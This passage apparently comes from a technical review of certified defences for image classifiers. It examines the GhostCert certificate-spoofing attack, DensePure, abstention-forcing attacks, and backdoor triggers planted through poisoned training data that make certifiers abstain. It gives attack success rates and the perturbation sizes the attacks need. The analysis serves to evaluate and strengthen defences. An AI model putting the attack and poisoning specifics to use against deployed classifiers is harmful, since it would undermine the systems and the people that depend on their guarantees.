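p(x) · exp( −‖x − x'‖² / (2σ²) )

where p(x) measures how common x is among natural images. The model therefore favours images that are both natural and close to x'. Suppose a cat photograph and a dog photograph are equally common and 10 apart, and σ = 0.5. If an attacker moves the cat photograph 2 towards the dog, the formula favours the cat by a factor of e^120, so the model undoes the attack. The attacker has to pass the midpoint, at a distance of 5. Beyond it, the denoiser finishes the attacker's work by reconstructing the dog.

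Real diffusion models only approximate this, and the classifier can still mislabel a good reconstruction. Even so, DensePure's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 67% at a radius of 1.0 and 42% at 2.0. The same classifier with a single-step denoiser reaches 60% and 31%.

### Success rates

For each defence and noise level, Vo and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet images that the defence certified with the right label. They tested the ensemble and a single ResNet-50 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and DensePure at 0.25 and 0.5. The budgets were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Shifting every colour value of an ImageNet image by 1.3 brightness steps produces a change of length 2, and shifting by 6.6 steps produces one of length 10.

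The experiments compared GhostCert with the original Shadow Attack and with a version of it restricted to the same budgets as GhostCert. In targeted attacks, the target for each image was the label of the next image in the dataset with a different label. A real attacker could pick an easier target. The paper reports targeted results for the single network and the ensemble, but not for DensePure.

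On the single network, GhostCert succeeded more often than both versions of the Shadow Attack at every noise level. These are the success rates against the stronger defences at σ = 0.25:

| Defence | Attacker's goal | GhostCert | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Any wrong label | about 100% | about 40% |
| Ensemble | Chosen wrong label | over 80% | just over 20% at most |
| DensePure | Any wrong label | 30–100%, depending on the budget | 30–65% |

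The ensemble stopped most Shadow Attacks but had little effect on GhostCert, so testing it only against the Shadow Attack would have greatly overestimated its protection. Penalties for visible patterns limit the Shadow Attack, which may have helped the ensemble.

The untargeted figures overstate how often GhostCert spoofs a certificate. In the paper's main text, an untargeted attack succeeds if the defence misclassifies the image, but in the extended version it succeeds whenever the defence does not certify the original label, so abstentions count too. A wrong label with a radius of 0.01 also counts, although a defender could easily reject a radius that small. The targeted measure is stricter because it requires a certificate for the chosen label. The targeted 80% against the ensemble is therefore better evidence of spoofing than the untargeted 100%, though it too includes certificates of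 any size.

The average spoofed radii have a different problem, because they cover only successful attacks. Suppose attack A succeeds on 20 easy images with an average radius of 0.5. Attack B matches it on those images and also succeeds on 60 harder ones with an average radius of 0.3, so its overall average is 0.35 and it looks weaker than A. This bias usually works against GhostCert, which succeeds more often. It may explain why GhostCert's average radii on DensePure were only comparable to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. Reporting the share of all 100 images that got a wrong label with a radius of at least r, for several values of r, would avoid both problems.

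### A spoofed radius at the ceiling

In one published example, the clean image has a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert makes a change of length 4 and gets a wrong-label certificate with a radius of 1.23. The Shadow Attack needs a change of length 13.28 on the same image and gets a radius of 1.14.

Certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so the change must be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 long. GhostCert's change is about two and a half times that. The share q of the clean image's noisy copies that already get the wrong label gives a tighter limit, because the spoofed radius is at most ‖δ‖ + σΦ⁻¹(q). With σ = 0.5, a spoofed radius of 1.23 requires a change of at least 2.4 if q is 1%, and at least 3.4 if q is one in 100,000. If q was that small, GhostCert's change was close to the shortest possible.

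The radius of 1.23 is almost certainly the largest that the sampling allows. Vo and colleagues computed certificates from 1,000 noisy copies instead of the usual 100,000, with α = 0.001. If the vote is unanimous, the lower confidence bound is 0.001^(1/1,000), or 0.9931, so the largest possible radius is 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5. They don't state σ for this example, but both attacks also get a radius of 1.23 in the paper's other example, which would be an odd coincidence at any other noise level.

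GhostCert's apparent advantage in radius is tiny. A radius of 1.14 corresponds to 998 votes out of 1,000, so the two attacks differ by only two votes. The more important difference is that GhostCert's change to the image was less than a third as long. With 100,000 noisy copies, the clean image's radius would rise only to about 0.47, while the spoofed radius could reach 1.9 if the vote stayed unanimous.

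The low ceiling also limits how much protection rejecting small radii can provide. Even at the strictest usable threshold, this rule guarantees a minimum change of only twice the ceiling, which is 1.2 at σ = 0.25, 2.5 at σ = 0.5 and 4.9 at σ = 1.0. All five budgets exceed this limit at σ = 0.25, and all but the smallest exceed it at σ = 0.5.

A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same for nearby inputs. Vo and colleagues accept that their attack doesn't invalidate any certificate, but they describe a certificate as a guarantee that the input is not an adversarial example in the chosen norm. The attacked image in this example has a valid certificate and is an adversarial example.

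### Why more noise makes spoofing harder

GhostCert did worse at higher noise levels, although it still beat the Shadow Attack. On the single network at σ = 1.0, certificates for a chosen label were hard to get even with a budget of 10. The ensemble was increasingly hard to attack at σ = 0.5 and 1.0. At σ = 1.0, the ensemble's spoofed radii were also smaller on average than those of the clean images, whatever the attack.

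The limit on the spoofed radius helps to explain this. To get any certificate at all for a label with share q, the attacker needs a change longer than −σΦ⁻¹(q):

| Label's share of the clean image's noisy copies | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |
| One in a million | 1.19 | 2.38 | 4.75 |

At σ = 0.25, every budget is large enough for all of these labels. At σ = 1.0, a budget of 2 is too small even for a label with a share of 1%, and a budget of 4 is too small for one with a share of one in a million. These tests pick labels without regard to the image, so the labels are probably often that rare.

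With more noise, the certificates also start to limit untargeted attacks. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 1.0, the single network labelled 44% of clean images correctly, and 19% of all images were labelled correctly with a radius of at least 2.0. No change shorter than 2 can flip the labels of that 19%. A defender who expects GhostCert has good reason to use more noise and reject predictions with small radii, but at σ = 1.0 the network labels fewer than half of clean images correctly.

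### Forcing the classifier to abstain

A failed targeted attack can still do damage if the classifier abstains. Vo and colleagues call this denial of service and report how often it happened on the single network, in per cent of images:

| Budget | GhostCert, σ = 0.25 | GhostCert, σ = 0.5 | GhostCert, σ = 1.0 | Restricted Shadow Attack, σ = 0.25 | Restricted Shadow Attack, σ = 0.5 | Restricted Shadow Attack, σ = 1.0 |
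|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 84 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 68 | 12 | 31 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 16 | 52 | 21 | 25 | 29 | 23 |
| 8 | 4 | 38 | 34 | 24 | 29 | 35 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 45 | 21 | 38 | 39 |

An image that leads to an abstention can't receive a spoofed certificate, so the table also gives upper bounds on GhostCert's targeted success rate. At σ = 0.5, the bound is 16% with a budget of 2 and 55% with a budget of 10. At σ = 1.0, it is also 55% with a budget of 10.

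At σ = 0.25, abstentions nearly vanish at large budgets, presumably because the attack moves most images into the target label's region. At σ = 1.0, abstentions increase with the budget. Larger perturbations more often remove the correct label's majority, but they don't always give another label a majority.

The GhostCert figures for σ = 0.5 are harder to explain. A budget of 2 at σ = 0.25 and a budget of 4 at σ = 0.5 are both eight times the noise level, yet the abstention rates are 8% and 68% respectively. Each network was trained for its own noise level, but that difference seems too small to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. Someone should repeat this experiment before relying on the 84% figure.

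Using only 1,000 noisy copies also makes abstention more likely. A certificate then requires about 550 votes, so a label with a true share of 53% usually leads to an abstention. With 100,000 copies, the same label would get a certificate, though a small one.

Causing an abstention generally takes a smaller change than spoofing a certificate. For the image with a clean radius of 0.40, a change of about 0.4 would cause an abstention if the boundary were flat, while spoofing a certificate with a radius of 1.23 requires a change of at least 1.63.

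Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) show how an attacker can plant the hidden trigger, or backdoor, that makes a certifier abstain. Their paper appears under two titles, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* and *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*. In their experiments, the trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of the image. An attacker who controls training can add a loss that destroys the guaranteed margin between labels whenever the square is present. An attacker who can only contribute data adds images with the square and random labels, so that the network learns no stable label for them.

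They tested certifiers that compute bounds on a network's outputs, such as CROWN-IBP, rather than randomized smoothing. On handwritten digits with an l-infinity limit of 0.02, a network trained for certification had certificates for 97% of ordinary images, whether or not the network had the backdoor. When the square was present, the share fell to 15% if the attacker controlled training and to 34% if the attacker only added 1% poisoned data. The largest drop in any of their experiments was 95 percentage points.

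Poisoned data can also produce certificates for wrong labels. One attack was designed to make the certifier abstain, but at a limit of 0.05 the network still certified 94% of images with the square. Networks trained this way labelled only 9% of such images correctly on average, so most of those certificates must have covered wrong labels.

If a fraction a of inputs leads to abstention and goes to a fallback, such as a simpler model or a human reviewer, the average cost per input is

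cost of the model + a · cost of the fallback

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as an automated prediction. If a prediction takes 1 unit of time and a person reviews every abstention, raising the abstention rate from 1% to 45% increases the average time per input from 11 units to 451. A backdoor can make the model abstain on any image that carries the trigger, but the attacker needs access to the training process or its data. GhostCert doesn't require that access, but the attacker has to compute a new change for each image.

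### Whether people notice the changes

Unlike Ghiasi and colleagues, Vo and colleagues ran a study with human viewers, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each budget, they showed ten pairs of images, each pair with one image from each attack in random order, and asked which looked more natural. One pair was instead a control with an obvious manipulation, used to exclude people who answered at random. They also excluded anyone who finished in under a minute, which left nearly 50 participants for the results they show in detail.

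| Budget | Share choosing the GhostCert image |
|---|---|
| 2 | 74% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 10 | 62% |

Viewers preferred GhostCert at every budget, but at 6 and above the preference rate was only modestly higher than the 50% expected from guessing. Each percentage is based on only nine real pairs, so a few unusual images could shift it by several points.

The study shows that GhostCert's images look better than the Shadow Attack's. This does not support Vo and colleagues' description of the changes as imperceptible, because both sets of images could still look obviously altered. A test of imperceptibility would require viewers to compare attacked images with the originals or say whether a single image had been edited. The preference for GhostCert is also clearest at a budget of 2, where the targeted attack is weakest at the higher noise levels.

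### Whether the denoiser is the better defence

Vo and colleagues conclude that DensePure remains the most effective of the defences they tested. That seems right at small budgets, where GhostCert's success rate against DensePure fell to 30%, while the ensemble offered almost no protection at the same noise level. But at the largest budgets, GhostCert reached 100% against DensePure too.

DensePure also used a different classifier, a large transformer called BEiT, while the other two defences used ResNet-50 networks. Some of its extra resistance may come from the better classifier. Testing BEiT with a simpler denoiser, or DensePure with a ResNet-50, would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the denoiser.

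GhostCert may also have been further from its full strength against DensePure, because the attacker needs gradients through a long, random denoising process. The published settings don't give the number of denoising steps or repetitions. Croce and colleagues re-examined nine adaptive defences and found them weaker than they had looked. DensePure's certificates remain valid whatever the attack, but they mostly don't cover changes of length 2 to 10, so the evidence that DensePure resists those changes is only as strong as the attack used to test it.

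Denoisers also make errors of their own. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, study the cheaper method that denoises in a single step. The diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it, which leaves

denoised image = x + σ · (actual noise − estimated noise)

The classifier therefore receives the image plus a leftover error, which grows with σ. This is a covariate shift: the classifier's inputs differ from those it was trained on. DensePure reduces the effect of any single bad reconstruction by taking a vote over 40 reconstructions. Xiao and colleagues found that without this vote, using more denoising steps lowered certified accuracy.

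Hedayatnia and colleagues instead train the classifier to tolerate the error. They draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that makes the denoised image hardest to classify, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. SmoothAdv trains on attacked images, whereas this method attacks the noise. On 100 ImageNet images, certified accuracy in per cent improved as follows:

| Radius | Classifier without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on random noise | Fine-tuned on adjusted noise |
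|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| 2.0 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| 3.0 | 13 | 22 | 29 |

The advantage over random noise is between one and seven images, so its exact size is uncertain. Larger certified regions around clean images should force a spoofing attack to make larger changes, but the tests don't include such an attack. The fine-tuned classifier may also label the reconstructions of an attacked image more consistently, which would increase a spoofed radius.

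*CEAR* trains each network in an ensemble with different noise and deliberately obscures the gradients and output scores, then extends randomized smoothing to certify the resulting ensemble. Obscured gradients can hinder an attack like GhostCert without removing the adversarial examples.
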